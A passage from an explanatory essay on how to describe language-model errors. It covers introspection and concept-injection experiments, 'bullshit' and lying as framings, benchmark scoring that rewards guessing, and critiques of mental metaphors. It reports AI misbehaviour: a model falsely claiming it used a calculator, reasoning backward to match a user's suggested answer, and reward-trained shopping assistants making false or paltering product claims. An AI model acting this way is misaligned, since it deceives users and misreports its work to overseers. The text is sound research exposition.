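| Find the square root of 0.64 | Calculates the root | Features for the square root of 64 led to the answer |
| Find the cosine of 23,423 | Claims to have used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, given the user's answer of 4 | Gives the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4 | The 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5 |

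They call the first case faithful reasoning, the second "bullshitting" (in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth), and the third "motivated reasoning". The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 looks like a reasonable approximation, but the problem is how the model got it.

Interventions supported this explanation. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model's output moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the written working on the cosine problem always arrived at whatever number the user gave, while on the square root problem the model kept finding the correct answer. Any user could run this second test, because it requires no access to the model's internals.

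The evidence for bullshitting is weaker because it rests on failing to find a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have used a statistical regularity that their method missed. They also had a good idea of what they would find in each case, unlike someone auditing an unfamiliar answer.

### Four criteria for introspection

The first author of the Haiku study has since set out what an accurate account would need in order to count as introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, applies four criteria to a model's self-report, meaning a statement about its own states or reasoning:

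- **Accuracy.** The self-report must be true. Claude's account of its addition fails this test.
- **Grounding.** It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer only because its training included that phrase.
- **Internality.** The causal influence must stay inside the model. If a model infers that someone has manipulated it by reading its own strange replies, that isn't introspection.
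- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must internally register that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate features for love, and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The stimulation may simply have made that word more likely.

Accuracy alone can't separate introspection from confabulation, since an invented explanation is sometimes right. The shoppers' explanations lacked grounding. If the stockings had differed in quality and the shoppers had chosen by quality, many would presumably have given the same reasons.

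### Injecting a concept

To test grounding, a researcher has to set the model's internal state and see whether the self-report follows. Lindsey did this with a method called concept injection. He recorded a model's activity when it received the request "Tell me about bread", for example, and subtracted its average activity for the same request about other words. The difference, v, represents the concept of bread. He then added it to the model's activity, h, in one layer while the model processed an unrelated question:

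h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and reported an injection before naming the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

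Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement can't explain the result. But the prompt helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just two of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

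Even the successes may include confabulation. One answer described the injected concept as "overly intense", and the experiment cannot show whether that was true. Lindsey also inferred a metacognitive representation rather than observing one directly. He based the inference on the fact that the model had to turn an injected concept into an answer to a different question, whether anything had been injected.

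Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He forced the model to respond to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its activity before the forced word, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the bread concept only after the forced word, didn't have this effect.

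The model's judgement about whether it had meant the word therefore depended on its earlier internal activity, but the reason it gave was invented. A single reply can contain both a grounded self-report and a confabulation. Unlike the model, the people in the face experiment usually accepted a switched choice without anyone tampering with their memory of it.

### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

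In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54 percent of its coherent responses. It named the right concept no more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple". Llama 3.1 405B also guessed "apple" most often. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words. They should have been related to the injected concept if the models could partly identify it.

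Other results separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model reported injections about as often, but it named the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Correct guesses also came later in an answer than wrong ones. These results suggest that the continuing injection pushed the model towards the word as it wrote, as in the "love" example. Lederman and Mahowald liken the pattern to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because the model has a real signal that something is unusual but invents a story about what it is.

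At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald then focused on layers where this happened less. At one of these, Qwen still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of coherent responses. It answered "yes" more often when asked whether it had received an injection, so they conclude that some introspection remains.

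Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but the researchers didn't change its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell injected trials from normal ones, but they often classed the gaslight trials as injections. That could be a sensible answer if the only other option is that nothing happened, but the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when given a third option for manipulation through the prompt. Their reports may therefore reflect sensitivity to anything irregular.

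Singh and colleagues want evidence of two things. One is privileged access, which means that the report must use information that isn't available from the input alone. An injection test meets this condition by design, but some other tests don't. In a 2025 study by Li Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers derived from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier with access only to the input words predicted the labels at least as well. When they shuffled the labels used to derive the internal measure, so that it no longer tracked the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

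They also require "second-order computation", in which the model represents its own state as a state. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of activity passed a threshold. It would detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. This is a fair objection to calling the ability introspection in a strong sense. But Lindsey's definition only requires a model to register one property of a state, such as that it is unusual, so the gaslight results are compatible with the modest ability he describes. The results do make that ability less useful, since someone debugging a model needs to know what went wrong.

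### Looking for the mechanism

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts and found a mechanism similar to the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "gate" features promotes the answer "No" by default. An injected concept activates "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but the carriers act on the same set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

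Post-training seems to create the ability to tell whether an injection has occurred. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. Training on example responses alone didn't produce it.

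But post-training also appears to suppress the reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activity that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a low success rate partly reflects the effect of training on what a model reports.

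*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept into the earlier text, but when the researchers read predictions from its intermediate layers, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document that argued AI introspection was possible raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The nearest human parallel may be in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which found evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect switches they don't report.

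The model also recovered some information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The document raised the amount from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes its name more probable anyway, so the result doesn't show that the model recognised the concept.

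In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. They scored only the first token of the response, so they did not have to interpret a written answer. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. Qwen3 4B averaged 54 percent, Llama 3.1 8B 44 percent and Gemma 3 12B 66 percent. They had selected concepts that each model located well, so typical concepts would probably give lower scores. Llama also wrongly reported a position in 37 percent of trials without an injection.

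In each model, Zou and colleagues found a set of 32 attention heads that affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two that helped select which position. When they redirected the selecting heads' attention to a different word, the models' answers tended to follow. This is good evidence of grounding, because the researchers changed one part of the report by changing the part of the mechanism responsible for it.

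### Reporting preferences that a model has learned

An injected concept is a crude disturbance, unlike anything in normal use. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, instead trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters and then asked it to describe their preferences. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes of some product. An option's score was

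U = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight for attribute i and the fraction places the option between the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose that Gregor Samsa, choosing a washing machine, has a weight of −100 for noise and −50 for price, and that the other attributes are equal. The loudest, cheapest machine scores −100. One that is halfway up both ranges scores −50 − 25 = −75, so he should choose that one.

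The training showed the model only which option each character chose, not the weights behind those choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model for the weights and compared its answers with those they inferred from its own choices. After 1,000 training steps, the model already chose well, but the correlation was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.83, so the model had learned to describe the preferences it acquired in training.

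Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a way to recognise grounded self-reports without checking whether they were true. They trained 32 pairs of small additions to the network's weights, one of each pair on the early version of the model and the other on the late version. For each addition, they measured how much each of its parts contributed to making choices and to reporting preferences. The similarity between the two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 is identical. The accurate reporters seem to have used more of the same parts for both tasks.

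The scores overlapped, however, so the method can distinguish groups of models but can't certify an individual one. Some models that reported accurately had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that one of these might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences accurately by a route unconnected to its choices, like a shopper whose plausible explanation happens to be true. A test of accuracy alone wouldn't reveal that its reports were ungrounded.

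### When the question changes the answer

A self-report may also be grounded in the wrong moment. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were on a scale from 0 to 9. They asked at every turn of 100 conversations and compared the ratings with probes of the models' internal activity. (The probes measure differences between, for instance, happy and sad styles of response, so the results don't depend on whether models have feelings.)

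Asking the model for a rating shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point after an ordinary message. Asking about the length of the previous response shifted them just as much. Where ratings and probes were positively and significantly related, the probe explained 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings when the researchers read it before the question, and 13.6 percent when they read it afterwards. The ratings therefore reflected the model's state after the question better than its earlier state, which the question was about.

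Changing the activity along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings had some causal basis in the model's internal activity. But a rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own concept in only nine of 32 cases, so a high rating for interest might be more closely associated with the "happy" direction than with the "interested" one.

### Is a causal link enough?

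In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) set a lower standard than Lindsey does. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. On their view, introspection can work by inference, as when people interpret their own behaviour the way they would interpret someone else's.

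In "Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?", Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan examine two self-reports from Google's Gemini models and count only one as introspection. When they asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". It had no way to do that and was most likely imitating human writers. They also asked an older Gemini model to estimate whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it correctly answered "relatively low", citing the consistency of its responses. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text on which the model based its estimate.

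One correct answer doesn't establish that link, since a model that always answered "low" would be right half the time. Given the same prompt at a high temperature, Gemini answered inaccurately. To be causally grounded, the estimate would have to track the setting. Even then it would fail Lindsey's internality criterion, because the influence passes through the model's own text. As Atkinson and colleagues note, Siyuan Song and colleagues object that introspection requires privileged access. Another reader or model could make the same estimate from the same text.

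Comșa and Shanahan's definition still helps separate a confabulation from an inference based on evidence. If Gemini's estimate rose and fell with the temperature, it would be informative, unlike the story about reading aloud. But such a causal link gives a developer no reason to trust the model's account over anyone else's. The model would need access to something that isn't in the text to justify that trust. The best evidence for such access comes from strong injections and specially trained preferences.

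### Asking a model why it erred

None of these experiments tested whether a model can explain an ordinary factual mistake. If Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer about Karpathy by saying that he and the paper's real authors all worked on image recognition, that would be a plausible hypothesis, but it would have about as much authority as the same hypothesis from anyone else who knew the field.

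A developer can test a model's explanation of its own error by changing the supposed cause. If the model's explanation is that a sentence in its instructions was ambiguous, the developer can rewrite the sentence and rerun the task several times, keeping everything else the same. If the error persists at the same rate, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. The developer can also give the transcript to a different model and ask why the first one erred. If both models give the same reason, the first model's explanation may have been based only on the visible text.

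Martorell and Bianchi's results suggest recording any internal measurements or token probabilities from the original answer before asking the model about it, because the question may change the state that the developer wants to examine. Detail and confidence don't make an explanation more credible, since the people who justified choosing a face they hadn't chosen sounded much the same as those who had really chosen it.

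## Bullshitting, lying and guessing: metaphors about motive

Bullshitting, lying and guessing attribute an error to the model's aims, whereas words such as confabulation and forgetting attribute it to the model's memory or to whatever checks that memory. The metaphors about motive suggest that the model could have given a better response, such as "I don't know", and that something other than accuracy led it to give this one. For a trained system, that is most likely a reward used in training.

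### Frankfurt's distinction

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a precise meaning in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. On the traditional definition, a person lies by stating something she believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. A liar therefore has to keep track of the truth, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading may try to impress the teacher without caring whether what he says is right.

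In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that bullshit "need not be false". He thinks the bullshitter deceives people about what he is up to. A student, for example, seems to be reporting what a book contains when he is really trying to get through the class. The epistemic concept of confabulation also covers statements that turn out to be true, but the fault there is in the speaker's grounds rather than in the aim that Frankfurt criticizes.

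### Hard and soft bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They noticed that some of his examples involve no deception. In one, Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to mislead him about it. Hicks and colleagues therefore call any statement bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about her agenda, and soft bullshit if she doesn't.

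"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If the program has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey the truth. Any intentions it does have must come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce text that passes for human writing. True sentences often make convincing text, so the program will be right more often than chance, but only as a by-product. The paper distinguishes ChatGPT from a rock, which also doesn't intend to convey the truth, on the grounds that ChatGPT produces text that looks like claims about the world.

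"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. Training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers think selection can give a system goals. If training selected ChatGPT for seeming like a normal partner in conversation, its goal might be to mislead people about what it is. If it has no goals, the person using it may still be a bullshitter, such as a student who hands in ChatGPT's essay without caring whether it is accurate.

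Hicks and colleagues also think the choice of word has practical effects. People who believe that a model hallucinates will try to fix its inputs, for example by connecting it to a database. They argued that these attempts hadn't worked well, because the model would use the retrieved text only to make its output more convincing.

The case for calling a language model's output bullshit even if the model has no intentions is weak. It makes "soft bullshit" fit every answer, including the correct ones. Hicks and colleagues accept this, but it means the term, like Hinton's argument from ordinary memory, can't explain why one answer is right and another wrong.

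The argument about intentions depends on what developers train models to do. Pretraining can fairly be described as imitating human text, but post-training now also rewards correct solutions to checkable problems. The pessimism about databases has not held up well either. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which access to search reduced false answers, but they warn that a model rewarded for guessing will still guess when the search finds nothing useful. Pantsar and Fabry reject "bullshit" as well as the clinical words.

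### Are models indifferent to the truth?

Probes of a model's internal activity can often distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and the features for known names influence whether it answers at all. One might expect a model completely indifferent to the truth to contain no such information.

Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the answers to which it assigned a 70 percent probability were right. It was less well calibrated afterwards. Training to imitate text had therefore produced probabilities that matched the model's accuracy on these questions, which weakens the claim that a system designed to imitate must be indifferent to the truth.

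This evidence doesn't fully answer Frankfurt's charge, because a bullshitter may know the facts and still not let them influence what he says. Nguyen and colleagues found that models used some, but not all, of their internal information about whether a question was answerable. Cheang and colleagues' results suggest a further limit, since much of this information may concern whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

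### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a measure of how far a model's claims depend on what they call its beliefs. For each statement, they ask the model a separate multiple-choice question and record the probability, p, that it gives to the statement being true. This counts as its belief. They then record the model's explicit claim, y, as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

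BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim, μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose there are four statements, and the model's beliefs in them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The index depends on which of them it claims are true:

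| Beliefs in the statements claimed to be true | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The model in the first row is sincere. The one in the second row claims the opposite of what it believes, which Liang and colleagues call systematic lying. Its index is low because, like Frankfurt's liar, it keeps track of the truth. In the third row, the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. The index is also low for an honest mistake, since a model can faithfully report a false belief.

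The last row shows a problem with the index, which is well above zero even though this model's claims strictly follow its beliefs. The index is high because the model guesses, asserting anything to which it assigns a probability of at least 20 percent.

The index also works badly for ordinary lying. Imagine a salesman who answers yes to almost every question about a product, even when he knows the real answer is no. Because his answers hardly vary with his beliefs, his index would be close to 1, like that of someone who had never read the specifications. Few human liars invert the truth every time, since listeners would soon work out the pattern.

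### Training a shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues used two small Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model to produce responses that raters like, and here the reward was for the shopper's immediate satisfaction. In each scenario, the shopper could see only the prices of three products and asked about a feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers varied what the assistant's prompt contained about the cheapest product. Llama 3 8B claimed that this product had the feature in the following shares of its responses:

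| Information in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Answers to the multiple-choice questions suggested that the models still had the relevant information, so Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly weakened the models' commitment to reporting the truth.

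This is good evidence for an explanation in terms of motive. The scenarios were the same before and after training, and in the last row the relevant fact was in the prompt, so a gap in memory can't explain the false claims. But "indifference" is too strong, because after training the model still claimed the feature much more often when the product had it than when it didn't. Some of the rise in the index may come from the model being more likely to assert things, as in the four-statement example. The measure of belief is also just another of the model's answers, in a different format. A probe of its internal activity would be more independent.

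Liang and colleagues also used a language model to look for four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and claims without evidence. Training made these 27 to 58 percent more frequent in the shop, but only about 8 to 10 percent more frequent in a broader test covering 100 assistant roles. The shop gave an especially strong incentive to mislead, because it rewarded pleasing a customer who couldn't check the facts.

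One of the four kinds was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant might describe an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. After training, the estimated harm that paltering did to shoppers' decisions nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four. Checking each sentence against the facts wouldn't catch it. Here the word "bullshit" draws attention to a fault that the word "hallucination" would not.

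It also points to changing what raters reward as a remedy. Some of the same researchers earlier proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a response. A rater who learned that the shopper had bought a television without the screen she wanted would presumably give the assistant a lower mark.

### The student in the exam

The bluffing student in Kalai and colleagues' comparison has a different motive from Frankfurt's bullshitter. He wants to be right, because right answers earn marks, and he guesses because a blank earns nothing. The comparison also explains why bluffs are often specific, since "30 September" might earn the mark for a date and "some time in autumn" won't.

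Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 30, while the second guesses and gets three right. The second model scores 73 to the first model's 70, although it has made 27 false statements. A developer who chooses between the models by score will pick the one that guesses.

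The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

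c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t = c − t

so answering pays only when c is greater than t.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper prints the penalty as 2, but that would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. A model that is 80 percent confident should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60 percent it should decline, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. Under this rule, the model that guessed on 30 questions would score 73 − 81 = −8, while the model that declined them would still score 70. A threshold of 0 removes the penalty and restores the usual scoring.

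Kalai and colleagues want developers to add these thresholds to established benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in software. They argue that separate tests for hallucination have little effect as long as the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

The derivation shows how a model should respond to get the best score, but not that existing benchmarks caused models to guess. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment training a model under the new rule. A benchmark can affect a model only if developers use it, or a similar reward, to train models or choose between them. The rule also works only if the model can estimate c reasonably well. If Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its answer about Karpathy a high probability, a penalty for wrong answers would not by itself lead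 it to decline.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In the current version, a wrong answer cancels out a right one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. This scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5.

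Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a "hallucination rate":

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so a model that gets 70 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 18 has a rate of 12/30, or 40 percent.

As of autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67, which implies that it answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. Since it fails to answer about 21 percent correctly, its hallucination rate, the share of those questions to which it gives a wrong answer, should be roughly 57 percent. With a threshold of 0.75, its score would fall to about 43.

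These rates can change quickly. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92 percent for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. This suggests that developers can reduce guessing without adding much knowledge, as the exam comparison would predict. But we can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI did this by changing the reward.

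A low rate doesn't always mean a model is good, because a model that declined every question would score zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. The rate also doesn't distinguish guesses from other errors. Confidently repeating a misconception from training data raises it as much as picking a birthday at random.

### When "lying" is the right word

Calling a model's false answer a lie should require evidence that the model had the correct information, that its output contradicted it, and that the false output served some purpose. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai don't qualify as lies, because there is no sign that it had the right date. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have used a calculator, which Lindsey and colleagues called bullshitting, is also hard to classify as a lie without evidence that the claim served a purpose.

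Some of the shopping assistants' false claims come closer to lying, because the response claimed that the product had a feature when the prompt specified that it didn't. The evidence of an intent to deceive is weaker. False claims became more common after training rewarded shopper satisfaction, but the model may have acquired a habit of saying yes without representing what the shopper would come to believe. One test would be to have the assistant describe the same product to a warehouse worker who isn't buying anything. If the false claims stopped, that would favour lying over habit.

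Detecting lies is therefore a different task from detecting errors. An error detector has to compare a statement with the world, while a lie detector has to compare it with the model's own information. If one assumes that every contradiction of that information is deliberate, there are four possible cases:

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model's information supports it | Correct and honest | Honest mistake |
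| The model's information contradicts it | Lie that happens to be true | Ordinary lie |

An error detector should flag the cases in the right-hand column, and a lie detector should flag those in the bottom row. Methods that measure uncertainty, such as semantic entropy, may miss a lie that the model repeats every time.

Researchers sometimes blur detecting lies with detecting false statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell called their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, but they trained the probe it introduced, SAPLMA, to tell true statements from false ones. Such a probe could help detect lies if its reading contradicted what the model was asserting. Researchers would need to test it on honest mistakes as well as lies, because a detector that flags both may only be detecting falsehood.

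The two kinds of error also need different remedies. An honest mistake may disappear when the model gets better information, such as search results. A fuller product database wouldn't have helped the shopping assistants whose prompts already specified that the feature was missing. Their developers would have to change what the training rewarded.

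## The case against describing model errors in mental terms

Some critics think the search for a better mental word is misguided, because the problem is describing programs in mental terms at all. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made an early version of this complaint in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He noticed that AI researchers often named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. He called such names "wishful mnemonics".

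*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that this researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, most of all himself. He said the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. The computer runs the loop identically under either name, so if the program looks less impressive after the change, the difference is due to the name.

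*Truly Part of You* describes an example from Drew McDermott. A program records that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, it is hard to see what the program represents about happiness.

This test is still useful, particularly in interpretability research, where researchers have to name the features they find. If Lindsey and colleagues had used the label "G0034" for the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating them would still have made the model name a sport for Michael Batkin, so the evidence for what these features do doesn't depend on the label. The "unknown name" features do less well on the test, because activating them during the Michael Jordan question didn't make the model decline, although a reader relying on the label might have expected it to.

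Farquhar and colleagues could replace the word "confabulation" without affecting their results, since semantic entropy would predict errors equally well whatever they were called. Smith and colleagues' comparison of a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, however, depends on the term.

### Three ways for a metaphor to fail

McDermott objected to names that assume what a researcher has yet to show. Pantsar and Fabry make the broader claim that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" don't help people understand chatbot mistakes even as metaphors. They start from Lakoff and Johnson's theory, on which a metaphor succeeds if a grasp of the source domain gives people a better grasp of the target domain. The mapping can be loose. Some items may have no counterpart, and one item may correspond to several. But they identify three ways in which a metaphor can still fail:

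- **The two domains aren't similar enough.** "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out the fact that a snake can kill you.
- **Nobody knows of a workable mapping.** They think "mathematics is poetry" fails for this reason.
- **The source domain is itself unclear.** "Life is hell" explains little, since many people understand life better than they understand hell.

They then argue that each of the popular words for chatbot mistakes fails in at least one of these ways:

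| Problem | Hallucination | Confabulation | Bullshitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual variability: people define the source term in different ways | Yes | Yes, unless one restricts it to memory | Only for the everyday concept |
| Systemic difference: chatbots lack something the source term requires | Conscious perception | A personal past to remember, and a need to make sense of it | Activities and an agenda of their own |
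| Perception-action mismatch: the term concerns perceiving, but a chatbot produces language | Yes | No | No |

Pantsar and Fabry conclude that these failures give some reason to distrust any metaphor for chatbot mistakes that draws on the human mind. The table follows their 2024 preprint. The abstract of the version they published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2026 mentions only hallucinating and bullshitting.

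Conceptual variability is the easiest of these problems to solve, because a writer can say which concept she means. Pantsar and Fabry accept this for confabulation. Their own example of a successful metaphor, the mind as a machine, also has a very broad source domain, since clocks and computers are both machines.

The objection that hallucination is a matter of perception, while a model's errors are actions, is stronger for chatbots, but it depends on a sharp line between perceiving and producing language. Pantsar and Fabry note that hearing voices is by far the most studied kind of hallucination. If the voices are inner speech that people fail to recognise as their own, these hallucinations begin with people producing language.

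Their case against "bullshit" is uneven. They object that even soft bullshit, as Hicks and colleagues define it, assumes the speaker has an agenda, which ChatGPT doesn't. But the term applies when a speaker doesn't intend to mislead anyone about her agenda, and a program without an agenda meets that condition.

Pantsar and Fabry are more convincing on hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead. "ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that people can usefully describe the program as if it had intentions, and that its developers designed it to seem like a being with beliefs. Pantsar and Fabry reply that describing a program this way doesn't give it intentions, and that the developers' aims are a separate issue from the chatbot's mistakes. They also say there was no evidence that OpenAI meant to deceive users in this way.

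### Is it only a manner of speaking?

Pantsar and Fabry give four replies to the possible objection that "ChatGPT hallucinates" is just a convenient expression that harms nobody. First, scholars who propose rival metaphors already treat the choice as important. Second, metaphors help people understand new things, so a bad one hinders understanding. Third, some people will take the words literally. Fourth, using the same words for people and machines may gradually make it harder to tell them apart.

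The risk that people will take a word like "hallucinate" literally is a better reason to think the word matters than the fact that scholars argue about it. Few people believe that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, but a chatbot writes in the first person and apologises when corrected. Pantsar and Fabry worry most about people who turn to chatbots for advice on emotionally sensitive matters. Experiments on readers would be needed to show whether the word adds much to the impression of a mind that the chatbot itself creates.

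They also consider the objection that these metaphors rely on everyday ideas of hallucinating or bullshitting, not on definitions from psychiatry or philosophy. They answer that scholars should use the more precise concepts when these exist, and that everyday concepts are no more uniform, citing research in which people disagreed about what counts as lying or pain. But people can accuse each other of lying and be understood, so a concept can be useful even if people disagree about its boundaries.

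### Would the same argument rule out "learning" and "attention"?

Of the three problems, Pantsar and Fabry raise only systemic difference against the scholarly version of every metaphor. It is also the hardest to apply consistently. They cite "I'm a little rusty today", from Lakoff and Johnson, as an informative use of the mind-as-machine metaphor. Minds and machines are very different systems, and minds have no metal parts to rust, but the expression works because people, like machines, may perform badly after a period of disuse. A missing feature therefore makes a metaphor fail only if the metaphor depends on that feature.

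In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the cognitive neuroscientist Anna Nobre describe how new sciences fill gaps in their vocabulary by taking terms from neighbouring sciences, which they call conceptual borrowing. They object to "learning" and "attention" as well as "hallucination".

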